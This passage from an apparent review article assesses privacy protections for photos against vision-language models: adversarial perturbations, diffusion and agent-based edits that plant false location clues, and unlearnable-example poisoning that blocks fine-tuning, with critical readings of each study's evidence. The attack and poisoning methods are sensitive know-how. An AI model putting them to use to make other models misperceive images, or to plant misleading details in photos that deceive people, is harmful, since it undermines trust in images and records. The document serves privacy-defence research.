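Perturbations computed on a complete VLM transfer less well. Fan and colleagues, whose method makes a model refuse only private questions, tested each protected photo on the two models not used to compute its perturbation. Those models still answered between 66% and 93% of held-out private questions, compared with about a third for the model that was used. The only visible transfer was between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which have similar architectures, and it was weak.

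PrivMark, which steers a model's hidden states away from personal traits, gave mixed results. Xing and colleagues computed perturbations on LLaVA-1.5 or Qwen2.5-VL at a budget of 26/255 and counted how many mentions of traits disappeared from other models' descriptions. They also tested random noise with the same per-pixel limit:

| Model asked | Random noise | PrivMark, computed on LLaVA-1.5 | PrivMark, computed on Qwen2.5-VL |
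|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.2% | 20.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.1% | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.4% | 24.0% | 35.0% |
| InternVL3 | 7.0% | 42.9% | 43.6% |
| GLM-4V | 13.5% | 37.7% | 26.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 11.6% | 13.9% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 44.9% | 56.6% | n/a |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.5% | n/a | 13.3% |

A perturbation computed on LLaVA-1.5 removed 24.0% of the trait mentions on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but random noise removed 21.4%, so the design of the perturbation accounts for only 2.6 percentage points. On Qwen2.5-VL, noise alone removed almost half of the mentions. Noise can have this effect because it blurs fine detail, and a model may describe a person in less detail when the image is less clear.

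The control also gives a sense of how much the counts vary by chance. The −1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash means the model mentioned slightly more traits in the noisy photos than in the originals. Xing and colleagues repeated their whole procedure seven times on the models used in the search, and the standard deviation of the suppression rate was as high as 3.1 points. They don't report this for closed models, but a gap of 2.6 points is too small to rely on. The gap of 13.6 points on Claude Sonnet 3.7, with Qwen2.5-VL as the surrogate, is more convincing.

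Even this control probably makes PrivMark look slightly more effective than it is. The noise is uniform, so each colour value moves by a random amount between −26 and +26 steps, and the typical change (the root mean square) is about 15. A signed-gradient search tends to push many values to the limit, so its perturbation may be stronger than the noise even though both have the same L-infinity norm. A stricter control would shuffle the computed changes between pixels, which would destroy the design but keep the strength exactly the same.

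Xing and colleagues have some evidence that the perturbation does more than blur. They ran the photos through a face recognition network that wasn't used in the search. The share of faces detected dropped by similar amounts with PrivMark (32.6%) and with noise (28.3%). Among the faces still detected, the average similarity between the original and altered versions was 0.50 with PrivMark and 0.75 with noise. So the pattern affects features that matter for faces, even in an unrelated network, but this doesn't stop closed models from mentioning a person's gender or age.

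ImageProtector removed more trait mentions from GPT-4o's answers than PrivMark did with either surrogate, for example 34.0% against 26.1% with Qwen2.5-VL. But with LLaVA-1.5 as the surrogate, ImageProtector also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on harmless questions about twice as much as PrivMark did.

Xing and colleagues attribute the problem to how each model maps pixels to hidden states. The steering vectors they extracted from Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 have a cosine similarity above 0.7 in every layer, so the target direction is similar in both models. But their different encoders and projectors turn the same pixels into different hidden states, so a perturbation computed on one model no longer moves the photo's hidden states in the intended direction on the other. The researchers suggest computing one perturbation against several encoders, as GeoShield does with its three CLIP models.

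The contrast between GeoShield and PrivMark may also come from the kind of information they hide. Locating a street to within 1 km takes fine details, which a perturbation can disturb fairly easily, while a model needs only a rough outline to write "woman". That can't be the whole explanation, because GeoShield also greatly reduced GPT-4o's accuracy within 2,500 km, with less than a third of PrivMark's perturbation budget.

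### Reasoning models and finer locations

Zhang and colleagues tested a method called ReasonBreak on models, including GPT-5, that work out an image's location in steps. Such a model might infer the continent from the plants, the country from the architecture and the neighbourhood from a sign. Zhang and colleagues argue that an error in an early step will lead to errors in later ones, so the perturbation should target the clues behind each step.

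ReasonBreak divides the photo into a grid of up to 64 blocks and gives each block a set of concepts, such as "Gothic architecture". For a new photo, Gemini 2.5 Pro supplies the concepts and their positions. From a large collection of image vectors $E$, the program then picks the one that is least like any of the block's concepts $C$. With $g(c)$ for the text vector of concept $c$, the choice is

$$e^{*} = \arg\min_{e \in E} \; \max_{c \in C} \; \cos\big(g(c), e\big)$$

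If a block has the concepts "tiled roof" and "palm tree", a vector with similarities of 0.3 and 0.3 to them is chosen over one with 0.1 and 0.5, because only the larger similarity counts. A trained network then turns the chosen vector into a pattern for the block, taking under a second per photo because it doesn't need a search loop. The network learned to make patterns that cause four CLIP encoders to give the altered block a different vector from the original.

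The test used DoxBench, a set of 500 photos with known coordinates, and a budget of 16/255. The scores are relative. If a model located 100 original photos correctly and 70 protected ones, the protection rate is 30%. Here is the share of correct first guesses that ReasonBreak removed:

| Model | State | Neighbourhood | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11.5% | 31.7% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 8.0% | 32.9% | 29.0% |
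| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.9% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 46.3% | 40.0% | 33.3% |

At twice GeoShield's budget, ReasonBreak removed about a third of the correct neighbourhood guesses made by the three closed models from OpenAI and Google. M-Attack removed only 16% to 21%. In the GeoShield study, M-Attack at 8/255 removed more than half of GPT-4o's correct guesses within 1 km. The newer models may be harder to mislead, but the two tests also differ in their photos and surrogate encoders. Neither paper tests the other's method, so we can't tell whether GeoShield would beat ReasonBreak on GPT-5.

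The results don't fit the idea of a collapsing chain very well. If the perturbation had broken the early steps, GPT-5 should often have named the wrong state, but it lost only 8.0% of its correct answers at the state level and far more at the neighbourhood level. This looks more like a loss of fine detail, although a model may also have enough separate clues to the state that losing a few makes no difference.

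The block-level figures rest on few photos. For GPT-5, the published rate of 29.0% for both ReasonBreak and AnyAttack matches 9 photos out of 31, and M-Attack's 22.6% matches 7. The small samples may also explain why ReasonBreak protected street-level locations on InternVL3 better at 8/255 than at 16/255. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that attacking reasoning differs from attacking perception. But the 58.3% rate at 16/255 is what 7 out of 12 photos would give, so a few different guesses could change it a lot.

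Owners would prefer the smaller budget of 8/255, but at that budget M-Attack and AnyAttack lost almost all their protection on Gemini 2.5 Pro. ReasonBreak also weakened but still protected better than either.

Readable text is another obstacle. All seven models in the study still found the location of two DoxBench photos, both of which contained prominent text naming it. Zhang and colleagues say that ReasonBreak isn't designed to stop a model from reading text and that doing so would probably require visible changes. The owner of the terrace photo would do better to cover the name on the menu.

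### A small test on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash

*VEIL-PGD* (cebeuq, 2026), a software release by a pseudonymous developer, reports results on more recent models. It is meant to make automatic captioning systems mislabel a photo, so that the photo is less useful as training data. Its aim differs from hiding a location, but it also depends on transfer to closed models.

The perturbation pulls the photo towards a false label, or decoy, and away from the true one. For an encoder that also handles text, with $f$ for the perturbed photo's vector, $f_0$ for the original's, and $e$ for the labels' vectors, the quantity to minimise is

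$$L = w_t \left[ \cos(f, e_{\text{true}}) - \cos(f, e_{\text{decoy}}) \right] + w_r \cos(f, f_0)$$

Encoders without a text part use the average vector of example photos in place of each label. The ensemble has 13 encoders, including the vision encoders of open VLMs such as Kimi and InternVL. Each round uses six of them, with at most two from the same family, and scales their gradients to equal length so that none dominates.

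When photos were perturbed within a budget of 6/255 and then JPEG-compressed, GPT-5.5 mislabelled 37.1% of those it had previously labelled correctly, and Gemini 3.5 Flash mislabelled 52.6%. The rate was 67.3% on the 13 encoders in the ensemble and 28.5% on open encoders not used in the search, including the one from Qwen3-VL-8B. Adding two very large CLIP-type encoders slightly reduced transfer, which fits the earlier estimate that an ensemble helps only as far as its members have different quirks.

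The test is too small to support firm conclusions about either model. It used 60 photos, and the percentages match 13 out of 35 for GPT-5.5 and 20 out of 38 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The combined rate is 45.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 33.8% to 56.6%. The release describes these cases as the models preferring the decoy, but its scoring rule counts any answer far from the true label.

*VEIL-PGD* reports no result for random noise. This omission matters more because the paper counts only photos that the model labelled correctly the first time, so the number of correct labels can only fall. If the model's answers vary between attempts, some labels would change even if the perturbation did nothing. Labelling the same photos again, once with random noise and once unchanged, would show how many of the 33 errors came from the perturbation.

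## Protection that gives up the per-pixel limit

A perturbation with a small per-pixel budget often does little against newer closed models. When Wang and colleagues ran GeoShield at 8/255 on everyday photos, Claude Opus 4.5 still located 17.1% of them within 1 km, compared with 19.4% of the originals. A larger budget would probably protect more, but at 16/255 or 26/255 the noise can appear as grain on a plain wall or in a clear sky.

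A limit on the L-infinity norm also rules out some changes that nobody would notice. If the edge of a roof tile moves sideways by one pixel, some colour values along it may change by 100 steps, far more than the 8 steps that a limit of 8/255 allows, yet the photo looks the same. Several newer methods therefore drop the limit. Some use an image generator to redraw the whole photo with slight changes, and others edit the details that reveal where it was taken.

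### Steering a photo towards a false location

Wang and colleagues use Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model trained to generate images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. It works on a compressed version of the image (the latent), which a decoder turns back into pixels. Each latent value affects a group of pixels, so changing it tends to alter texture or shading instead of adding speckle.

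The method first works backwards from the owner's photo to a partly noisy latent from which the diffusion model can rebuild it. It then steers the rebuilding with GeoCLIP, which has one encoder for photos and another for GPS coordinates. GeoCLIP is trained to give similar vectors to a photo and the place where it was taken, so Wang and colleagues expect it to be a better guide than ordinary CLIP to the clues that closed models use.

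The owner's program picks a false location $G'$ and repeats four steps as the noise decreases:

1. It decodes the current latent $z_t$ into an image $x_t$.
2. GeoCLIP compares the image with the false location.
3. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the latent.
4. The program shifts the latent slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next denoising step.

With $V$ for GeoCLIP's image encoder and $E$ for its location encoder, the loss is

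$$L = 1 - \frac{\cos\big(V(x_t), E(G')\big)}{\tau} + \gamma_{\text{smooth}} L_{\text{smooth}}(x_t) + \gamma_{\text{edge}} L_{\text{edge}}(x_t, x_{t+1})$$

The location term falls as the photo's vector approaches the false location's vector. Dividing the cosine similarity by $\tau = 0.07$ gives it about 14 times as much weight relative to the other terms.

The smoothness term adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. Two sky pixels that differ by 1 colour level add 1 to it, while noise that makes them differ by 16 adds 256. This term alone would reward blurring the church's roofline, so the edge term penalises changes to outlines. It measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel and compares this with the same measurement in the image from the previous step, $x_{t+1}$ (the steps count down).

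The result resembles the original photo because the method starts from that photo's latent and takes small steps. Neither appearance term compares the result with the original, and nothing limits the total change.

The program makes 15 passes through the denoising steps, adjusting the starting latent after each. One photo takes about two minutes on an Nvidia RTX 4090, roughly three times as long as GeoShield takes. The owner needs only a rough estimate of the coordinates to choose a distant false location.

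### How much the closed models still worked out

The main test used DoxBench photos of private places with people in them. These are the results for five closed models, all of which now have successors:

| Model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.1% → 2.3% | 59.3% → 33.2% | 6 → 54 km |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.8% → 4.3% | 50.6% → 33.3% | 11 → 41 km |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% → 2.3% | 56.8% → 35.6% | 5 → 41 km |
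| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% → 3.0% | 61.1% → 46.4% | 18 → 26 km |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 6.9% → 0.0% | 29.8% → 18.2% | 60 → 327 km |

The method is good at hiding the exact spot. With M-Attack at 8/255, the models still located between 1.8% and 13.8% of the photos within 1 km, depending on the model. But Wang and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that their method consistently beats the others at 25 km. On average, the five models still located 33.0% of the photos within 25 km under M-Attack and 33.3% under the diffusion method.

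A stranger could therefore still find the right city for about a third of these photos. Photos of private places without people got less protection, with median errors of only 13 to 26 km. Wang and colleagues found refusals too unreliable to make up for this.

Steering photos towards a false location also didn't move the models' guesses there. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that DoxBench covers only California. When Wang and colleagues steered a subset of the photos towards Canberra, GPT-5 still placed 96% of them within 750 km of the true location. The steering seems only to make the guesses less precise.

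Part of the effect may come from lost detail. Diffusion models reproduce small text poorly, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. In their purification test, a different diffusion tool reduced the share of unprotected photos that GPT-5 located within 1 km from 20.0% to 6.7%, although Claude Opus 4.5's share fell only from 23.3% to 20.0%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 30 photos. Rebuilding the photos with Stable Diffusion but without GeoCLIP would show how much the steering adds.

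On Street View images from around the world, the median location error was already 107 to 423 km for the original photos, and 303 to 721 km for the protected ones. The reported percentages fit a sample of only 99 photos, so GPT-5's drop from 5.1% to 2.0% of photos located within 1 km would be a drop from five photos to two.

According to the paper's introduction, the method moves guesses more than 2,500 km from the true location. The only figure that large in the main results is the average distance between Qwen3-VL Plus's guesses before and after protection. The model's average error relative to the true location was 1,880 km.

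The Street View test also raises doubts about GeoShield. With GeoShield at 8/255, GPT-4.1 still located 84% of the photos within 2,500 km, compared with 38% in the GeoShield designers' test at the same budget. Different photos, prompts or settings could explain the gap, but a photo's owner can't count on the 38% figure.

### Captions, labels and unsafe content

Wang and colleagues also checked whether protected images remain useful for other purposes. A language model rated GPT-5's captions of everyday COCO images 9.83 out of 10 for accuracy and completeness after protection, down from 10. CLIP ranked the correct label first for 50.0% of the images both before and after protection. OpenAI's moderation tool, which platforms use to detect harmful pictures, correctly classified 84.3% of the images in an unsafe-content test set, down from 85.7%.

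These results suggest that the method preserves the main content of a picture, as one would expect from such slight redrawing. But the captioning and labelling scores could come from as few as six images, and the moderation scores are consistent with a difference of one image in 70. The tests also provide little evidence about fine detail, and a friend who asks a model to read the menu on the terrace might get a worse answer.

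### Storing the original inside the protected copy

Subtracting a simple pattern cannot restore a photo that a diffusion model has redrawn. In *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (July 2026), Lu, Li and colleagues address this with CloakDiff, a method that hides the original inside the protected version. It is meant for services that protect uploaded photos but sometimes need to recover the originals in a trusted setting.

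CloakDiff first edits the photo with Stable Diffusion. If $f$ is a CLIP image encoder, $x$ the original, $x'$ the edited photo and $y$ an unrelated target picture, the loss is

$$L = -\lambda_1 \cos\big(f(x'), f(y)\big) - \lambda_2 \lVert C(x') - C(x) \rVert + \lambda_3 \lVert S(x') - S(x) \rVert$$

Here $C$ and $S$ are the diffusion model's attention maps, averaged over its layers. $C$ measures how strongly each area of the picture is linked to each word of a caption, and $S$ how strongly the areas are linked to one another. Minimising the loss makes CLIP's encoding of the photo resemble that of the unrelated picture and disturbs the links between words and areas, while the last term of the loss preserves the layout.

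A second network $F$ then combines the edited photo and the original into the file that the owner publishes:

$$x_{\text{pub}} = F(x', x), \qquad x \approx F^{-1}(x_{\text{pub}})$$

The network is invertible, so it can also run backwards to recover the original. One image generally can't hold two images of the same size exactly, although Lu and colleagues call the recovery lossless. They report that the recovered photo's peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when errors are smaller, was 44.4 dB before saving, 36.4 dB after saving as PNG and 30.3 dB after JPEG compression. These values correspond to typical errors of about 1.5, 3.9 and 7.8 colour steps.

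The drop with PNG probably comes from rounding. An owner has to save the photo before posting it, so 36 dB is a more realistic figure than 44 dB. Many platforms also use JPEG. The recovered photo would be fine for viewing but not an exact copy.

Lu and colleagues also require recovery to work from the protected image alone, without a password or other secret, so anyone who obtained the network could also run it backwards to recover the original. An owner who keeps the original file avoids both problems.

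The evidence that CloakDiff protects photos comes from nine open models. On Qwen2.5-VL, descriptions of the protected and original photos had a wording overlap (ROUGE-L) of 46, where 100 means identical, compared with 68 or more for earlier attacks. On LLaVA, the overlap was 46 for CloakDiff and 50 for the best earlier attack. A lower overlap shows that the description changed, but not that it left out anything private.

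In a second test, Lu and colleagues asked three models about people's sex, income, education, occupation and marital status. Qwen2.5-VL's score for occupation fell from 0.39 to 0.18, but LLaVA's score for education fell only from 0.43 to 0.38. They report an average reduction of 45%, although their published scores give about 41%. The scores are also hard to interpret. If they are accuracies, even the best model was right about sex for only 42% of the unprotected photos, which is worse than random guessing. Many of the replies may therefore not have contained a guess.

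### Editing the clues themselves

Redrawing the whole photo doesn't help much when a sign names the town. For owners who want to hide the region or country, Wang and colleagues offer an optional step that repaints houses, trees and plants. Three other methods use editing as their main protection. They rely on the observation that the most important clues to a location are often small and unimportant to the picture, which *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls visual-geolocation asymmetry.

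GeoCloak uses one AI agent to list the clues in a photo and guess the location, and another to plan the edits. It scores each clue by how precisely it reveals the place, and starts with the clue that has the highest ratio of score to area. Suppose a terrace menu has a score of 0.9 and covers 2% of the photo, while a church has a score of 0.8 and covers 20%. The ratios are 45 and 4, so the menu comes first.

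GeoCloak's planner can replace text or an object, erase something, add a misleading item, or change the style of a background building. It can also add a perturbation with a per-pixel limit. The program undoes any edit that changes the main objects or lowers the photo's CLIP similarity to the original below 0.85. The process normally stops when the guessing agent names the wrong country, or after 20 rounds.

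Across 11 combinations of models and questioning methods, GeoCloak lowered the share of photos that models placed in the right city from 41.2% to 9.9%. GeoShield lowered it to 19.7% and M-Attack to 24.5%. Most of GeoCloak's protection comes from the edits. On the Im2GPS3k photos, the share fell from 24.1% to 5.1% with edits alone, 15.4% with perturbations alone and 4.0% with both.

GeoShift, the method of Shi and colleagues, makes the remaining clues agree on a false place. A model notes what should stay the same, such as the climate, plants and terrain, and chooses a distant location that fits. It then changes about three details per photo on average. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, Shi and colleagues compared this with simpler changes:

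| Change to the photo | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 48.4% |
| Faint watermark naming a false place | 15.6% | 43.6% |
| Removing the clues | 10.9% | 44.0% |
| General editing towards the false place | 9.5% | 33.9% |
| GeoShift | 2.5% | 9.1% |

Removing clues barely affected the choice of city in this test, presumably because the weaker clues that remained still pointed to the true city. GeoShift also reduced Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy within 1 km from 25.7% to 3.8%.

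*VeilLens* gives the owner more control. The owner chooses how precise a location guess is acceptable, such as the region but not the city. A model then marks the clues that reveal more and explains why each one matters. The owner accepts or rejects each proposed edit. An image generator then repaints the accepted areas, and a model checks the result for remaining clues.

Gemini 3.1 Pro located 40.2% of 500 street photos from European cities to within 0.5 km. VeilLens cut that share to 14.6%, compared with 17.4% for a single editing request to OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 25.2% for GeoShield. At 100 km, GPT-Image-2 did slightly better than VeilLens, with 50.4% of photos located against 52.8%. The main advantage of VeilLens over a general image editor may therefore be that the owner can see and decide what changes.

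VeilLens mostly repaints clues without inventing a new location, yet it protected photos much better than simple removal did in Shi and colleagues' test. This may be partly because VeilLens checks again for leftover clues, but the two tests used different photos and attackers.

### Less dependence on a particular model

Shi and colleagues prefer edits to perturbations because an edited sign gives every model the same false information. A perturbation works only if it affects the stranger's encoder, so one tuned to today's models may stop working on later ones. The results for GeoCloak support this argument. GeoCloak used Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan its edits, but they also worked against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose city-level accuracy fell from 51.3% to 13.8%, and against GPT-5.4, whose accuracy fell from 39.5% to 12.2%.

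The protection depends on how many clues the planning model finds. When Shi and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with a smaller open model as the planner, GPT-5-mini located 5.5% of the photos within 1 km instead of 2.5%. A future model might recognise a hillside or a street layout that today's planners miss. In 65% of GeoShift's failures, the attacking model detected contradictions between clues and rejected the false ones.

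These tests mostly avoid photos with famous landmarks, which are a harder case. Shi and colleagues left them out, and Wu and colleagues excluded photos in which a world-famous landmark was clearly the subject, removing 21% to 55% of each dataset. They reason that someone who photographs the Eiffel Tower wants people to know they were in Paris. That may not be true of someone whose photo has a recognisable church in the background.

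Like GeoShield, GeoCloak and GeoShift send the unprotected photo to a commercial planning model, and they also send the true location. GeoCloak can run entirely on open models, but then 7.4% of the Im2GPS3k photos were still located to the right city, compared with 4.0% when it used commercial models. With commercial models, GeoCloak takes a median of 8.3 minutes and costs a median of $0.32 per photo.

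### What happens to the photo as a record

People can still read the menu and recognize the church behind the terrace in a photo with an ordinary perturbation, but edited photos can mislead people as well as models. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a ship's name changes from "Surprise" to "Endeavour", "Berkeley" becomes "Sydney", an Australian flag replaces the American one, and a faint watermark adds a place and a date in 2023. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a French licence plate and a European sofa replace Moroccan ones. In another, a saguaro cactus appears among rocks in Namibia.

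Two people rated GeoCloak's photos 4.43 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 2.53 for GeoShield's and 2.63 for M-Attack's. But a convincing photo can still contain false details, and GeoCloak's automatic check can pass a photo with the wrong town on a sign as long as the main objects and general appearance stay the same.

Erasing a detail harms the record less than replacing it, because a blank sign gives no false information. Erasure is often enough to hide the city. When GeoCloak's protection stopped at the city level, 37% of successful edits were erasures. At the country level, only 17% were erasures, and text replacements were the most common at 37%. An owner willing to reveal the country can therefore often avoid adding false details.

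Wu and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse such editing for deception, but argue that their subtle edits are less suited to it than general image generators. That isn't very reassuring, because small, plausible changes are the hardest to notice. Changing a menu in a family photo does little harm if the owner keeps the original, but an edited photo could mislead a journalist, an insurer or a court.

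*VeilLens* lets the owner approve each edit, so the changes are at least deliberate. The 25 participants in its study preferred the protected image in 70.7% of responses. GeoCloak's interactive version also lets owners mark areas that must stay unchanged and undo individual edits.

Edits are harder to keep consistent across several photos of the same place. If one photo of a terrace points to Sydney and another to Lisbon, a stranger who compares them will notice. Shi and colleagues suggest editing all the photos together towards one false location, but this can't change an unedited photo of the same terrace that a friend has already posted.

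## Making images useless for training a vision-language model

The perturbations and edits described so far act on a model while it reads the published photo, whereas protection against training has to affect what a model learns from that photo. Suppose a company trains a model on the photo, and months later someone shows that model a different, unaltered photo of the same person and asks for a name. The new photo carries no perturbation, so the owner depends entirely on what the model learned from the published one. Researchers therefore judge these methods by the trained model's accuracy on unaltered images, and lower accuracy means better protection.

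If $\delta$ stands for the changes to all the training images and $\theta$ for the model's weights, the owner's problem is

$$\max_{\delta} \; L_{\text{clean}}(\theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{train}}(\theta;\, x+\delta)$$

Nobody can directly solve for the pixel changes that make images useless for training a large model, because testing each change would mean training the model from start to finish.

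### How an easy pattern displaces the content

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, introduced a cheaper substitute called error-minimising noise. For training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it solves a min-min problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The owner adjusts the pixels in the inner minimization, and the company adjusts the model's weights in the outer one, so both lower the same loss. A lower loss protects the owner's images because training changes the weights only as far as the model makes errors. The model learns almost nothing from an image it already labels correctly with near certainty.

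The owner's program trains a small surrogate model for a few steps, then changes the pixels with the signed-gradient loop to lower the loss further. It repeats both until the surrogate makes hardly any errors.

A small example shows how this blocks learning. A logistic regression has to tell photos captioned "Anna" from photos captioned "Ben" using two inputs. One is a facial feature of strength 1 that points to the right person in 80% of the photos. The other is a faint pattern that the owner added to every photo of Anna and inverted for every photo of Ben. Its strength is 3 because small changes add up over many pixels. Both weights start at zero, and the step size is 1.

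1. In the first round, the weight on the face rises to 0.3 and the weight on the pattern to 1.5, because the pattern is stronger and never wrong.
2. The model now gives the right caption a probability of at least 98.5% on every training photo, so there is little error left to correct.
3. In the second round, the weight on the face rises by only 0.004. Without the pattern, it would have risen by 0.23.
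4. On a clean photo of Anna, the pattern is missing. Even if the facial feature points the right way, the model gives "Anna" a probability of only 57%. Training on clean photos would have brought this to 80%.

Real perturbations seem to work as shortcuts of this kind. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a linear model to predict an image's label from its error-minimising noise alone. It fitted 100% of the examples, while the same kind of model reached 49.9% on the clean images. They also found that simple synthetic patterns, made without optimisation, blocked learning about as well as computed noise.

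With a budget of 8/255, Huang and colleagues' noise cut ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 19.9%. ResNet-18 is a small image classifier, and CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny images in ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. But a network with a low score may still have learned something useful. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023), a transformer trained on such data reached 49.6% after its last layer was retrained on 5,000 clean images, compared with 37.4% for one that started from random weights. A company with some clean data can therefore recover part of what the noise was meant to hide.

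### How much has to be protected

Accuracy falls to 19.9% only if every training image carries the noise. When Huang and colleagues protected 80% of the images, accuracy was 86.9%. Training on the clean 20% alone gave 84.3%, so the protected images added little to accuracy but didn't reduce it.

For a private person, the share of their own photos that is protected matters more than the protected share of the whole dataset. Huang and colleagues protected all the training photos of 50 people in a face dataset that also included 10,525 other people. The trained model recognised those 50 people in 16% of their clean test photos, compared with 86% for everyone else. It could still judge fairly well whether two photos showed the same protected person, because it had learned from the other faces which features distinguish people. So even protecting all of one's own photos may not stop a model from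 matching a face to a reference photo.

### From labels to captions

Photos on social media come with free text instead of labels from a fixed list. CLIP learns from such image-text pairs, but because nearly every caption is different, the images don't fall into classes that could each share one perturbation.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples*, responded with multi-step error minimisation, which also changes the captions. The method puts a trigger $t$ of three or five words in front of each caption $T$ and adjusts it together with the noise on the image $I$:

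$$\min_{\delta,\, t} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{f} \; L\big(f(I+\delta,\; t \oplus T)\big)\right]$$

Here $\oplus$ means joining the two texts. Words can't change in small steps as pixels can, so the program uses gradients to estimate which replacement words would lower the loss, then tries the best candidates. This can produce odd captions, such as "Conde matsu grinding a man and two dogs in the snow."

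The triggers helped most on smaller datasets. After training from scratch on 29,000 clean images from Flickr30k, a CLIP model ranked a correct caption among its top ten for 46.5% of test images. Image noise at 8/255 cut this to 9.6%, and adding a three-word trigger cut it to 3.8%. On the larger MS-COCO set, the result was 1.7% with or without the three-word trigger added to the noise.

### What a pretrained model already knows

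Most people fine-tune an existing vision-language model rather than train one from scratch, which means they continue its training on a smaller dataset of their own. Liu and colleagues tested protection against fine-tuning using pretrained CLIP models and photos of 200 celebrities under changed names. After fine-tuning on unprotected photos, a ResNet-50 version ranked the right name in its top ten 80.7% of the time. Protection with a three-word trigger cut this to 6.7%. On ViT-B/32, a version that divides images into patches as current vision-language models do, protection computed on the ResNet lowered the rate only from 94.0% to 93.3%.

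The type of network can't be the whole explanation, because protection computed on a ResNet had worked against a ViT-B/32 trained from scratch. Two later studies of image classifiers point to pretraining. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images that were all protected with error-minimising noise, and it still reached 61.8% accuracy, compared with 84.1% on clean data. A pretrained network already has useful features for shapes and textures, so it depends less on the shortcut.

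Freezing the early layers, so that training can't change them, reduces the noise's effect further. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), accuracy on protected images was 18.5% with training from scratch and 64.9% with the first two of four pretrained blocks frozen. The paper's explanation is that these layers respond to natural image structure and filter out much of the noise. This matters for VLMs because people who fine-tune them often leave the vision encoder frozen.

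Li and colleagues' method, BAIT, partly overcomes the problem. It searches for patterns strong enough to override an image's content, so that adding the "ship" pattern to a picture of a dog makes the surrogate classify it as "ship". At 8/255, BAIT cut the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.4%. It is unclear whether BAIT would work on a VLM, because it relies on a fixed list of classes.

### Protecting a collection against fine-tuning

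*To See is Not to Learn* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents MMGuard, a method for owners of images paired with questions and answers, such as news outlets or dataset curators. MMGuard changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 and inserts a few trigger words into the question. In each round, it briefly fine-tunes surrogate models on the protected data, then adjusts the pixels and words to lower the loss further.

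A second loss term addresses the model's existing knowledge by changing where the answer gets its information. In one version, the term pushes the answer tokens' attention towards the trigger words and the most heavily altered image patches. If a single target token received a share $a$ of the attention, this term would be $-\ln a$, so raising the share from 5% to 90% would lower it from 3.0 to 0.1. A clean photo with an ordinary question contains neither target, so the model can't use the connection it has learned. Another version only requires the attention pattern to differ from the one on clean data.

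Training loss was lower on protected data than on clean data, often by a factor of 10 to 100, as one would expect if the models had found a shortcut. When the owner knew which model the attacker would use (Qwen3-VL-4B), fine-tuning on protected data often left that model about as accurate as before or less accurate.

For unknown targets, Zhao and colleagues computed the protection on Qwen3-VL-4B and MiniCPM-V-4 and tested it on five other open models. These are the accuracies on clean questions about medical scans, with all the training data protected and the first version of the attention term:

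| Model | Before fine-tuning | Clean data | Only images protected | Images and text protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.0% | 58.8% | 55.0% | 52.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 37.5% | 52.1% | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 53.9% | 59.2% | 57.4% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.3% | 52.0% | 50.6% | 47.5% |
| GLM-4.1V | 0.0% | 58.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |

Full protection lowered the attacker's accuracy by 3.8 to 6.8 percentage points. With 451 test questions, a single difference of that size could be partly due to chance, but accuracy also fell on the other five datasets, usually by 3 to 8 points.

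Protection made fine-tuning less effective, but several of these models still kept most of its benefit. Llama 3.2 rose from 0% to 52.1% on protected data. Much of that rise may come from learning the expected answer format, which perturbing the image content is unlikely to prevent. InternVL3.5 started at 53.9%, so learning the format probably mattered less, and protection removed about 70% of its gain.

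Mixing in clean data weakened the protection but didn't fully remove it. Models trained on the mix were less accurate than the clean comparison at nearly all shares of protected data, although on four of the six datasets accuracy didn't fall steadily as that share rose.

The trigger words in the text are harder to rely on. The owner of a question-answering dataset controls the questions, but someone who scrapes holiday photos will probably write new ones, which removes the triggers. The image protection alone lowered the five models' scores on the medical questions by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 5.5 for images and text together. The triggers are also conspicuous. Raters, half of them research team members and half language models, scored the naturalness of the text at 2.0 out of 3, down from 2.9.

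### Separating a face from a name and a car

*DP²-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who targets one person. The attacker collects a few photos of the target, writes descriptions that include the person's name, belongings and relationships, and fine-tunes a VLM on them. Anyone who then shows the model a new photo of the target can learn whose car is in it or who the target's partner is. The test dataset covers identity, ownership and five kinds of relationship, with ten people in each category and about 25 images per person.

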